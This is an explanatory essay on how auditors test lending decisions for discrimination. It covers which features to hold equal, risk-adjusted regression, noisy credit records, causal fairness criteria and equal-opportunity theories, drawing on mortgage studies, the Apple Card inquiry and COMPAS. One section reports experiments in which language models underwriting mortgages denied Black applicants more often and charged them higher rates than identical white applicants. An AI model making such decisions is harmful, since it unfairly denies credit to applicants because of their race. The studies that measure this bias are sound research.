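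In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, published by the news site The Markup in 2021, Martinez and Kirchner analysed more than two million applications from 2019 for conventional home loans, meaning loans without government insurance. With 17 factors held equal, including income and debts, lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants. The figure was 70% for Native American applicants, 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants.

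Industry groups objected that the analysis lacked credit scores. The journalists could not have included them, because the government withholds the scores from the public records to protect borrowers' privacy. The objection is still sound, because if Black applicants have lower scores on average and lenders use the scores, some of the 80% reflects the scores and not race, though we can't tell how much from the objection alone.

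Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, could measure how much gaps change with the features held equal because they had confidential records. They also had the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which check whether a loan meets the standards of government or government-backed institutions and do not use the applicant's race. The systems recommended approval less often for minority applicants, who had lower credit scores and borrowed more relative to their means.

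In a 2021 draft, Bhutta and colleagues report that these recommendations explain part of the gap in refusals. Lenders often set tougher standards than the systems do, so the researchers also held the applicants' recorded risk factors equal, which explained most of the gap. In the published version, they estimate the remaining gap at 1 to 2 percentage points and attribute at least part of it to risk factors missing from the data.

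The automated recommendations can reveal such missing factors. Suppose a system recommends approval for 92% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants with the same credit score, debts and down payment. The system isn't given their race, so the groups must differ in something else it uses, such as savings. A lender that also considers savings will refuse a larger share of the Black applicants even if it treats everyone alike. This shows that lenders may have had another reason for their decisions, but not that the reason was a good one, since a system that doesn't use race can still give too much weight to savings.

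A gap of 1 to 2 points is also larger than it sounds, because refusals are rare. In the sample used by *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024), lenders refused 6.5% of 2,067,993 conventional home-purchase applications from 2018. If a lender refuses 6% of white applicants, a gap of 2 points means it refuses Black applicants a third more often. At the same 6% rate, The Markup's 80% would be a gap of almost 5 points. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that credit scores and other confidential data account for much, though perhaps not all, of what The Markup found.

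*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2024 working paper) concludes that differential treatment has played a smaller role in recent years than earlier research suggested. This conclusion covers only people who applied. The ABA Banking Journal (2022) reports that the researchers acknowledged their data could miss lenders who unfairly discourage people from applying. They also warned that overt discrimination might return if the government relaxed its enforcement of fair-lending law.

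Researchers still publish studies using less detailed records. *Persistent Racial Disparities in U.S. Home Mortgage Lending* (2025) analyses nearly one million applications from 2007 to 2016, matching applicants on features that include income and loan amount. It reports persistent racial disparities and calls them evidence of algorithmic and systemic bias. The public records for those years contain neither credit scores nor debt-to-income ratios, so the industry's objection to The Markup applies even more strongly to this study.

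### Accepting only the features in a pricing grid

By contrast, Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, hold very little equal. They study mortgage interest rates, including those on loans that lenders sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two large government-backed mortgage buyers. These buyers guarantee the loans against default and charge for the guarantee according to a grid of credit-score and loan-to-value ranges.

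Once a lender has paid the fee for the right cell, the loan's buyer covers any loss from default. Bartlett and co-authors therefore argue that differences in credit risk cannot justify different interest rates within a cell. The conditioning set needs only the two features in the grid. Adding another, such as income, would excuse differences unrelated to the lender's risk, even if it predicts default.

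Black and Latino borrowers still paid higher interest rates than other borrowers in the same cell. In a 2019 working paper, the researchers put the gap at 0.079 percentage points for home purchases and 0.036 for refinancing. The home purchase gap adds about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. The published version estimates the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year. For loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at online and traditional lenders, so automation had not removed them.

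The main weakness of this argument is that the interest rate is only part of the price. A borrower can pay an upfront fee, known as discount points, for a lower rate. If two borrowers in the same cell receive the same offer, and one pays $3,000 in points while the other takes the higher rate, their rates will differ even though the lender treated them alike. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, studied loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration and found that such choices may account for the apparent gap in rates. Lenders also have costs unrelated to default, such as the future fees they lose when a borrower repays early.

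Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo control for any risk factor that might have guided a lender's decision, because they want to know whether lenders treat similar applicants differently. Bartlett and co-authors control only for factors they consider a valid reason for a higher price. The studies address different questions, so both results could be right.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, though they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar experience. The card's issuer, Goldman Sachs, reviewed both couples' files and raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

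For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or unlawful disparate impact.

The published findings don't give the gap before or after the regression, or list the features it held equal. Readers therefore can't tell whether women and men had similar outcomes before any adjustment or whether differences in their credit records explained a large gap. For the individual complaints, the bank cited factors such as credit score, income, debts and missed payments.

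Among the couples who complained, the investigators found that spouses often had different credit records, though many of the couples believed that spouses with shared finances should receive the same terms. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one. Lenders treat a longer and more varied record as evidence that a person can manage credit.

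If couples more often put a mortgage in the husband's name, the wife has a thinner credit record even when both contribute to the payments. An auditor who holds credit history equal compares her with men who also have thin records. That may be the right way to check whether the bank applied one standard to everybody, but it leaves out why her record is thin. The New York State Department of Financial Services warned that lawful credit scoring can carry forward past discrimination.

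### Different models, the same data

The studies so far concern real lending decisions. Hurlin and colleagues instead studied decisions from six types of credit scoring model, which allowed them to compare the models on the same applicants. They tested each model for statistical parity, then for conditional statistical parity within classes of similar applicants.

On the German data, all six models failed both tests when sex was an input. Without it, five passed both and the sixth, a neural network, failed both. The faulty labels for sex make these results useless as evidence about women and men, but they show that conditioning doesn't always change the test result.

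On the Taiwanese credit card data, holding the features equal changed the pass-or-fail result for two of the six models, both trained without sex as an input. The table gives p-values, where each is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the model met the criterion. A model fails if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Statistical parity | Conditional statistical parity |
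|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, a combination of many decision trees | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Neural network | 0.049 | 0.149 |

The verdicts changed mainly because a test over several classes needs a larger total deviation to reject parity, so the change doesn't show that differences in risk explained the gap between women and men. If the researchers used two classes, as they did for the German data, the p-values imply that the chi-squared statistic fell only from 5.3 to 5.0 for XGBoost and from 3.9 to 3.8 for the neural network.

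The following table brings the lending results together. A dash means that a study's main results give no such figure.

| Study | Data | Features held equal | Raw gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munnell and co-authors | Boston mortgage applications, 1990 | Finances, credit history and loan-to-value ratio, among others | 18 points in refusals | About 8 points |
| The Markup | US conventional mortgage applications, 2019 | 17 factors, without credit scores | — | Black applicants 80% more likely to be refused |
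| Bhutta and colleagues | Confidential US mortgage applications | Credit scores and other recorded risk factors | More than twice the conditional gap | 1 to 2 points in refusals |
| Bartlett and co-authors, 2019 version | Government-backed US mortgages | Credit score and loan-to-value ratio, as grouped in the pricing grid | — | 0.079 points of interest on purchases, 0.036 on refinancing |
| New York State Department of Financial Services | Nearly 400,000 Apple Card applicants | Credit characteristics | Not published | "Similar" outcomes |
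| Hurlin and colleagues | Taiwanese credit card clients, two of six models | Class of similar clients | Statistically significant | Not significant |

The conditional gaps are not directly comparable because they concern different decisions, groups and years. Only the Boston study allows a full comparison, in percentage points, of the gap before and after the features are held equal.

### Too few features or too many

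An auditor can hold too few features equal or too many. Holding too few equal can lead the auditor to blame a lender for gaps that come from differences in applicants' risk. This error is called omitted-variable bias, and the mortgage industry said The Markup's analysis made it.

A lender can apply one standard to everybody and still approve fewer Black applicants, for instance if fewer of them have clean payment records. An auditor without access to those records may mistake the gap for unequal treatment.

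Holding too many features equal can excuse criteria that serve no purpose. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, explain it with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company required a high-school diploma for certain promotions, which excluded most Black employees. The court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance.

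*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the paper by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, presents the case as a small model in its supplement. An employee's experience, E, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. H is 1 for an employee with a diploma and 0 for one without. The probability of promotion is E × H, so nobody without a diploma gets promoted.

Suppose 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and experience is the same in both groups. The average promotion rate is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% for white employees and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% for Black employees. The gap is zero among people with the same experience and diploma status, but it averages 20 percentage points when only experience is held equal. Holding both equal correctly shows that the company did not use race directly, but it hides the effect of a diploma requirement that did not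 help choose better workers.

A regression with every available feature has the same problem. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, point out that an analyst who includes a feature implicitly accepts it as free of racial motivation. If a company required a diploma in order to exclude Black employees, controlling for the diploma would hide intentional discrimination.

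The additional features in the confidential mortgage records reduce the risk of omitted-variable bias, but holding each one equal also needs a justification.

### Holding estimated risk equal

Jung, Corbett-Davies, Shroff and Goel propose risk-adjusted regression, which avoids the choice between a short and a long list of features to hold equal. It uses all the recorded features to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay, and then holds only that estimate equal. A feature can therefore justify a difference in approvals only to the extent that it predicts repayment.

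Let μ be the probability that an applicant would repay if the lender granted the loan. The requirement is

P(d = 1 | μ, G = a) = P(d = 1 | μ, G = b) for every value of μ.

This is conditional statistical parity with μ as the only member of L. To estimate the gap, the analyst fits the equation

log[p / (1 − p)] = g(μ) + θ × woman,

where p is the probability of approval, "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and g describes how approval changes with risk. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of approval. A negative θ means that women have lower odds than men with the same chance of repaying. If the lender approves everybody above a threshold, a straight line for g would fit badly, so the analyst can use a separate constant for each band of risk.

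Suppose every applicant has a 90% chance of repaying, but a lender approves 80% of applicants who already have an account with it and 40% of everyone else. If 70% of men and 30% of women have an account, the lender approves 68% of men and 52% of women, so women's odds of approval are about half of men's. The 16-point gap disappears when account status is held equal, but remains when risk is held equal, because all applicants are equally likely to repay.

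Jung and colleagues tested the method on police stops instead of loans. Between 2008 and 2011, the New York police recorded 2.2 million pedestrian stops. Officers could frisk people they suspected of carrying a weapon, and the records show whether they found one. The researchers estimated each person's probability of being found with a weapon and compared frisk rates among people with the same estimate.

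| Held equal | Odds of a frisk for Black pedestrians, relative to white | Odds for Hispanic pedestrians, relative to white |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 | About 1.7 |
| All recorded features | About 1.2 | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | About 2.0 | About 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | About 2.0 | About 1.6 |

Holding every feature equal removed most of the disparity, but holding risk equal made it larger than the raw disparity, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon. The two results differ partly because officers recorded "furtive movements" more often for some groups, although this was a poor predictor of a weapon. A regression with all the features counts such movements as a valid explanation, while risk adjustment gives them almost no weight.

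The researchers checked the method on artificial data in which the decision to frisk did not depend on race. The regression with all features correctly found almost no direct use of race. But among people equally likely to carry a weapon, the true odds ratios of being frisked were 1.6 for Black and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, and risk-adjusted regression recovered both almost exactly.

The outcome test, an older method, also needs no list of features. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing how often approved borrowers in each group repay. If Black borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show why this can fail. Suppose white applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, and Black applicants either 99% or 50%. A lender that approves everybody above 90% uses the same standard for both groups, yet its Black borrowers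 repay more often. Risk-adjusted regression avoids this error by comparing people with the same risk.

### What counts as equal risk?

The analyst faces a smaller version of the choice of features when estimating μ. Jung and colleagues include the protected attribute because it can improve the prediction. If women repay more often than men with the same financial record, a model that omits sex would underestimate women's chance of repaying.

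A lender that obeys a ban on using sex can still produce a gap if the same credit record predicts different repayment rates for women and men. Suppose 94% of women and 90% of men with a certain record repay. The lender gives both a score of about 92% and refuses them if its threshold is 93%. Men with a better record, whose true chance of repaying is also 94%, may score above the threshold and get a loan. The lender then favours men among people with the same true risk, although it treats identical records identically.

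Hurlin and colleagues raise the same difficulty with car insurance. Women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving history and other recorded features. An insurer that charges the same price to women and men who match on these features satisfies conditional statistical parity but charges the women more than their risk warrants.

Repayment is known only for people who got a loan. To estimate μ for rejected applicants, the analyst must assume that they would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same record. That assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something in an interview that is not in the file. The approved applicants may then have been safer than the rejected ones, in which case the model overestimates how many rejected applicants would have repaid.

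Jung and colleagues address such errors by asking how large a hidden factor would have to be to change the conclusion. In the police data, they allowed for one that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The disparities remained. In the later version, the analyst instead sets a limit, ε, on the average difference between true and estimated risk:

(1/n) × Σ |true risk − estimated risk| ≤ ε.

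The method then finds the smallest and largest disparities compatible with the data and that limit. If the range includes zero, the measured gap could come entirely from errors in the risk estimates. The data alone cannot determine the right value of ε, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the analyst believes the records are.

### Noisy and biased credit records

Credit records are probably not equally accurate for every group. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly Is Noise?*, found that US credit scores are noisier predictors of default for historically underserved groups. The main cause is the limited information in their credit files, which often contain few past loans, so a better scoring formula would not help much.

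Risk adjustment can miss the resulting harm. For example, in each of two groups, half the people might have a 98% chance of repaying and the other half an 82% chance. Members of group A have long credit histories, so the lender can tell the two halves apart. Members of group B have almost no credit history, so the lender assigns them all the group's average, 90%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
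| True chance of repayment | 98% for half, 82% for half | 98% for half, 82% for half |
| Estimated chance | 98% for half, 82% for half | 90% for everyone |
| Approved at a threshold of 92% | 50% | 0% |

The estimates are correct on average in both groups. The lender applies the same threshold to everyone, so an auditor who relies on the same estimates finds no unequal treatment at equal estimated risk. But half of group B cannot get a loan despite having a 98% chance of repaying, while people in group A with the same chance can. If the groups are the same size, the average error in the estimates is 4 percentage points, so the auditor would have to set ε to at least 0.04 to allow for it.

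Noise doesn't always reduce approvals. If the threshold were 88%, the lender would approve everybody in group B and only half of group A. Noise hurts a group when the group's average estimated risk is too high for approval, because the lender can't tell the safest members from the rest.

Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise across groups would cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by about half. The estimate comes from a model of the mortgage market, not an experiment. It matters for interpreting the small conditional gaps in the mortgage data, because holding credit scores equal treats the disparity caused by their unequal precision as explained.

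Credit records can also be wrong in one direction. The New York State Department of Financial Services notes that payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, usually don't report repayment to credit bureaus, while unpaid loans often appear in credit reports. Two people may repay equally reliably, but if one of them uses payday loans, that person's credit report may show only the payday loans that went unpaid. To correct this error, a lender would need records of the missing repayments, not just more data of the same kind.

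### When only race differs

Holding every feature equal means comparing two applications that differ only in the applicant's race. A model that isn't given race will score both the same, but a large language model can respond to the applicant's race or name if either appears in the file.

Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. They took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and varied the applicant's race and credit score to create 6,000 files. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* reports their main finding, that the models recommended denying Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants.

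At a credit score of 640, the main model approved white applicants 95% of the time and Black applicants less than 80% of the time. On average, Black applicants needed a score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Models from three companies showed disparities. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

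With every financial feature held equal, the gap in the language-model experiment was more than 15 points, far larger than the 1 to 2 points that remain in real mortgage decisions. The two gaps measure different things because the models were not making loans for a bank. But omitted features can't explain the experimental gap, because the researchers wrote both versions of each file.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five models on simulated mortgage applications. The racial gap in recommended interest rates was larger when the prompt gave little information about the applicant than when it included more financial details. The models may have used race as a substitute for the missing information, though other explanations are possible. Even with the added details, all the models except Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, showed a larger racial gap than an earlier study had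 found in actual mortgage rates with similar features held equal.

Newer tests have mixed results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same financial details but names associated with Black or white Americans. It reports that the models' decisions were fair but their internal processing still contained bias. A model may therefore pass a test of its decisions while still distinguishing between the groups internally.

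The design may also make equal decisions more likely. Incomes ranged from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. If the researchers drew both evenly and independently, about two-thirds of the applicants asked for more than five times their annual income. Bias can change few decisions when the applicants' finances already make refusal almost certain. Applications close to the approval threshold would provide a stricter test.

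*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (October 2026) found a disadvantage for a different group. The experiment included a request for a $10,000 consumer loan. Every applicant earned $50,000, had a credit score of 680 and had made no late payments in five years. The researchers varied race, gender, age, citizenship and education, each with two options, for 32 possible combinations. The models rated each application from 0 to 100.

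In this experiment, a higher rating for graduates is not necessarily arbitrary, because a degree might predict future earnings even among people who now earn the same. Comparing the ratings of white and Black applicants with the same education is cleaner. The prompt states each trait outright, which may make a model more cautious about race than if it had to infer race from a name.

*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the work of mortgage agents, which help loan officers check applications. Non-English names systematically influenced whether the models classified an applicant as foreign. The best commercial model scored 80.8% on F1, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases. A method for adjusting the models' confidence raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

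## What makes a feature legitimate?

A conditional gap may be small because the lender treats applicants alike, or because the auditor controlled for the wrong features. The formula for conditional statistical parity works with any list of features. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper on the demographic make-up of AI-generated content, points out that the reason for choosing one list over another has to come from outside the formula.

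A feature can also be acceptable in a model without justifying a gap between groups. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) makes this distinction. An insurer may use many features to predict claims, but when it compares groups, it may control only for the "permitted variables" among them, which may vary by type of insurance. Similarly, a lender might keep postcodes in its model and still be responsible for any gap they cause.

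Writers have given three main reasons for treating a feature as legitimate: it predicts the outcome, it lies on an acceptable causal path from the protected attribute to the decision, or applicants are responsible for it.

### Prediction is not enough

The simplest defence of a feature is that it predicts repayment. This defence assumes that a lender may treat people differently to the extent that they differ in risk. Žliobaitė and colleagues set a similar condition for an explanatory attribute, and also require that it be related to the protected attribute. An analyst can check both conditions in the data.

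But a proxy for a protected attribute can also predict repayment. Suppose 95% of men and 90% of women repay, and 80% of women but only 20% of men shop at a certain store. Within each sex, shoppers and non-shoppers repay equally often. With equal numbers of women and men, 91% of the store's customers repay (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 95%), compared with 94% of everybody else. A lender that used only this feature and a threshold of 92% would refuse all the customers, approving 80% of men and 20% of women. An auditor who compared women and men with the same shopping habits would find no gap in approval rates.

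An auditor can catch a feature that serves as a proxy for sex by checking whether it still predicts repayment within each sex. That check is not enough for a postcode, which may carry information about both race and property prices.

Žliobaitė and colleagues encountered this problem in the Adult dataset, a collection of census records in which men have higher incomes than women. They tested features one at a time as explanations for this gap. Race explained none of it. A feature called "relationship", whose values include "wife" and "husband", explained a large part. But hardly any women are listed as husbands or men as wives, so holding the feature equal leaves almost nobody to compare. The feature explains the gap because it encodes sex, and Žliobaitė and colleagues again leave lawyers to decide whether it is legitimate.

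Whether a lender needs a feature also depends on what else it could use. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a hypothetical bank whose model includes an applicant's number of joint accounts, which is closely tied to marital status. The bank's statistician finds that the model predicts default just as well if this feature is replaced with military service, which is unrelated to marital status. The bank then no longer needs the number of joint accounts, even though that feature is as predictive as it was before.

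Reuben Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that even calling a feature "relevant" involves a judgement. A lender that predicts any late payment will give lower scores to people with irregular wages. If it predicts only money it never recovers, it may rate the same people as safe. The lender cannot determine from the data which of these it ought to predict.

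### Which causal paths are acceptable?

The "wife" and "husband" example suggests asking how a feature came to be related to sex. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a causal graph to trace these relationships and distinguishes two kinds of feature. A resolving variable is a feature that sex influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. A proxy is a feature through which sex should not affect the decision, such as a name. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if sex influences it along a path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

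Many features will be labelled neither resolving variables nor proxies, and Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two attitudes to them. A sceptic objects to every path from sex to the decision unless a resolving variable justifies it. Someone with the "benevolent viewpoint" allows every path unless it runs through a proxy. For example, if a model uses an applicant's type of phone and nobody has classified that feature, the sceptic objects but the benevolent observer does not. Conditional statistical parity is closer to the sceptic's position, because only features in L can justify a gap.

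Approval records alone do not reveal the paths. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on observed data can determine in general whether a model shows unresolved discrimination. A simplified case illustrates why. Suppose everybody with long employment has a high income, everybody with short employment has a low one, and fewer women than men are in the high category. The lender approves people with high incomes. The auditor accepts length of employment as a resolving variable, but not income. Either of these histories could have produced the records:

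- Sex → length of employment → income → approval. Women took more career breaks, and pay rises with time in the job.
- Sex → income → approval, with income → length of employment. Employers paid women less, and badly paid people left their jobs sooner.

The lender satisfies conditional statistical parity, with length of employment held equal, whether women took more breaks from work or employers underpaid them. In the first case, sex affects the lender's decision only through length of employment, and the auditor accepts that effect. In the second case, none of the effect passes through length of employment.

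Deleting a proxy from the model may not remove its influence either. Suppose high rents in one district reduce residents' savings by 2,000 euros, and a lender's model gives one point per 1,000 euros saved. Residents lose 2 points because of where they live, even if the model never receives the postcode. Under the method of Kilbertus and colleagues, the model would use the postcode to add the 2 points back. It is debatable whether a lender should do this, since these residents do have less money to fall back on.

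### From statistical parity to predictive parity

Path-specific fairness criteria apply to individual causal paths instead of features. They require the protected attribute to have no effect on the prediction along paths judged discriminatory, but usually set no limit on its effect along the others. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) require the attribute's effect on the prediction along each accepted path to equal its effect on the actual outcome along that path. They call the accepted paths the business-necessity set, after the legal defence that a practice serves a real business need.

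Take a graph with two paths from race to repayment:

- Race → income → repayment
- Race → postcode → repayment

Suppose 94% of group A and 88% of group B repay, and that income accounts for 4 points of the difference and postcode for 2. The gap in average predicted repayment then depends on which paths count as necessary:

| Paths accepted as necessary | Required gap in average scores |
|---|---|
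| None | 0 points |
| Postcode only | 2 points |
| Income only | 4 points |
| Both | 6 points |

If no paths are accepted, the score must not differ by race, which is statistical parity. If both are accepted, the score should reflect the whole difference in repayment. A model that correctly learns the repayment rate for every combination of features does this, and it also satisfies predictive parity, which for a score is the calibration described earlier. Statistical parity and predictive parity cannot both hold when the groups repay at different rates, but Plečko and Bareinboim treat them as the two ends of a range, on which a society picks a point by deciding what counts as necessary.

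Their rule is usefully stricter than conditional statistical parity because it also limits the gap that a legitimate feature may produce. Suppose income accounts for only 4 points of the difference in repayment between two groups, but a lender exaggerates its importance so that it produces a gap of 9 points. The lender can still satisfy conditional statistical parity by treating both groups alike at each income, but it would fail this rule.

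Plečko and Bareinboim tried the rule on COMPAS, a system that scores how likely people are to reoffend, with data from Broward County, Florida. They imagined a court that accepted only differences due to age and sex. Race directly shifted the predictions by about 6 percentage points, though it had almost no direct effect on actual reoffending. Another 7.7 points came through the charge and earlier offences, which the court had not accepted. Those features accounted for only 5.1 points in actual reoffending, so the predictions would probably have broken the rule even if the court had accepted those features.

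The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to draw the causal graph, and how they draw it affects the results. Plečko and Bareinboim give the postcode as an example of a feature that the protected attribute does not cause, but that is hard to defend for race in a country where discrimination has shaped where people live. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, a study of mortgage refusals in New York State, treats neighbourhood characteristics in the same way, and admits that reclassifying them would lower the estimate of direct discrimination.

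*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even when people agree on the causal graph, data cannot always identify the effect along a single path. It therefore assumes that people keep their rank, which nobody can observe. Under this assumption, a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women would, as a man, earn more than 70% of comparable men.

The effect of one feature can also depend on another. *PopResume* (2026), a study of hiring, divides features into job qualifications, which fall under business necessity, and proxies for demographic group. Suppose a lender refuses only people who have both a low income and an address in a poor district. For an applicant with neither, if income is lowered first, the refusal comes only once the address changes too, so the address appears to cause it. If the address changes first, income appears to cause it. *PopResume*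 averages the two orders, which would assign each feature half the blame. This is a reasonable convention rather than a finding about what caused the refusal.

People who draw a causal graph have to state their assumptions about the world, and the two histories above show why that matters, but the graph does not show which paths are fair. Kilbertus's later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), describes the labelling of proxies and resolving variables as a matter of "deliberate judgment calls".

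### Choice and circumstance

Theories of equal opportunity offer a basis for making those calls. Their premise is that people may fare differently because of their choices, but not because of circumstances they cannot control. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, accordingly divide features into those for which people are morally accountable and those that are arbitrary. One version, which goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, requires

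F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e).

F is the distribution of a benefit u, e stands for the features for which people are accountable, and c and c′ are two circumstances. If u is approval, c is sex and e is L, the condition is conditional statistical parity. So the criterion has a moral foundation if L contains exactly the features for which applicants are accountable. If L is empty, the criterion treats all applicants as equally deserving of a loan.

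The economist John Roemer objects that circumstances also affect how much effort people make. He would compare people who hold the same rank within their own groups. In an example from Heidari and colleagues, adapted here to loans, Alice has been in her job for five years and Anna for three, while Bob has been in his for five and Ben for seven. If length of employment is in L, an auditor compares Alice with Bob. Roemer would compare Alice with Ben, because each has the longest employment among applicants of their own sex.

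*Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) observes that ranking avoids having to divide a person's record into effort and circumstance. But if the risk of default depends on years in the job, Alice is a riskier borrower than Ben, and a lender that treats them alike will lose more money on people like her. Ranking also treats all women as if their circumstances were the same, even though Anna may have spent four years caring for a parent and Alice none.

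Credit records seldom show whether a problem was the borrower's own fault. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) explains the usual distinction between brute luck, such as an illness, and option luck, such as the result of a gamble. If one person misses three payments because of cancer and another misses three because of a bad investment, their files may look identical. Some critics find the distinction too harsh, because people can deserve help even when their trouble was their own fault.

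Groups raise a harder problem. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, consider two groups born with the same potential. If one group makes worse choices on average, it seems that something other than individual choice must have caused the difference. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would disqualify every feature that is unequally distributed between the groups. L would then contain nothing that could explain a gap, and conditional statistical parity would amount to statistical parity.

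Hertweck and colleagues resist that conclusion. On some views, parents who read bedtime stories to their children do nothing unjust, even if the habit is more common in one culture and gives that culture's children an advantage. So an auditor who relies on responsibility also needs a theory of which circumstances are unjust, and philosophers disagree about that. Heidari and colleagues leave the division of features to experts and the people affected, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies decide it democratically.

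### Income, employment, credit history and postcode

The three accounts give different verdicts on some of the most common features in lending:

| Feature | Does it predict repayment? | Is the causal path acceptable? | Are applicants responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Yes, if ability to repay counts as necessary | For hours they chose, but not for unequal pay |
| Length of employment | Often, but check within each group | Disputed | For leaving a job by choice, but not for a break they could not avoid |
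| Credit history | Yes, if lenders recorded it evenly | Yes for actual missed payments, no for uneven recording | Only for payments they could have made |
| Postcode | Often | Usually not | Mostly not |

Income is the easiest feature for a lender to justify, because it helps predict repayment and meets a business need, even when an employer has underpaid the applicant. It is one of the hardest to assess under a theory of responsibility, where only the part that reflects the applicant's own choices is legitimate, because a payslip does not show which part that is.

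Length of employment is less clearly legitimate. It may indicate a steady income, but it may also reflect who stayed at home with the children. As described earlier, Verma and Rubin treat it as both a legitimate factor and a proxy for gender in the same paper. A lender with current income data could check whether length of employment still improves its predictions. If it doesn't, there is little reason to include it in L.

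For credit history, Hertweck and colleagues discuss an example from Binns in which women appear less likely to repay, possibly because lenders let men pay late. Suppose men and women miss payments equally often, but lenders overlook half of the men's missed payments. A man with one recorded missed payment has missed two on average, while a woman with one has missed only one. An auditor who matches applicants on recorded missed payments would therefore compare women with less reliable men. If both were approved at the same rate, the auditor would not see that the women deserved a better chance.

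Another possible reason is that more women are single parents and have trouble repaying. In that case, the records are accurate, and a missed payment means the same thing for both sexes. Credit history passes the test of prediction, and a lender could argue that it is necessary. But someone who believes that society unfairly leaves the costs of raising children to women would not consider the resulting gap justified.

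Whether postcode is a legitimate feature depends partly on the loan. For a mortgage, local house prices affect how much the lender recovers after a default. They matter much less for an unsecured car loan. Even for a mortgage, the lender could use a valuation of the house instead, and postcode would then add little except information about who lives nearby. Heidari and colleagues list postcode among the arbitrary features, though people with enough money have some choice about where they live.

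### When features carry earlier discrimination

All four features can reflect the effects of past injustice, as the earlier cases of unequal pay and thin credit files illustrate. Matching applicants on these features treats those effects as a fair explanation for the new refusals.

Rajamanickam tries to measure how much of a gap arises in this way, using 89,465 New York mortgage applications from 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Adjusted for neighbourhood, the estimated gap is 7.9 percentage points. About 6.1 of these points, or 77%, arise through differences in debt-to-income ratio, credit score, income and loan-to-value ratio. The other 1.9 points are the estimated direct effect of race, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6.

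The split is unreliable because the public records contain no credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from borrowers' interest rates and, for rejected applicants, from the lender's stated reason for refusing. The inferred score therefore depends partly on the lender's decision, which it should help explain.

Rajamanickam calls the four features legitimate and also describes the 6.1 points as structural inequality. Both descriptions may be right, because a high debt burden can be a good reason to refuse a loan and still be the result of discrimination.

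The usual reply is that a lender is responsible for its own conduct, not for every injustice its applicants have suffered. Rajamanickam argues similarly, and would remedy this part of the gap mostly outside the individual decision, through wealth redistribution, community investment and reform of underwriting guidelines. The principle that philosophers call formal equality of opportunity supports this reply, because it requires only that decision makers judge everyone by the same relevant qualifications. Heidari and colleagues point out that this demands little, since an employer that requires a degree from everybody complies even if prejudice keeps women out of higher education.

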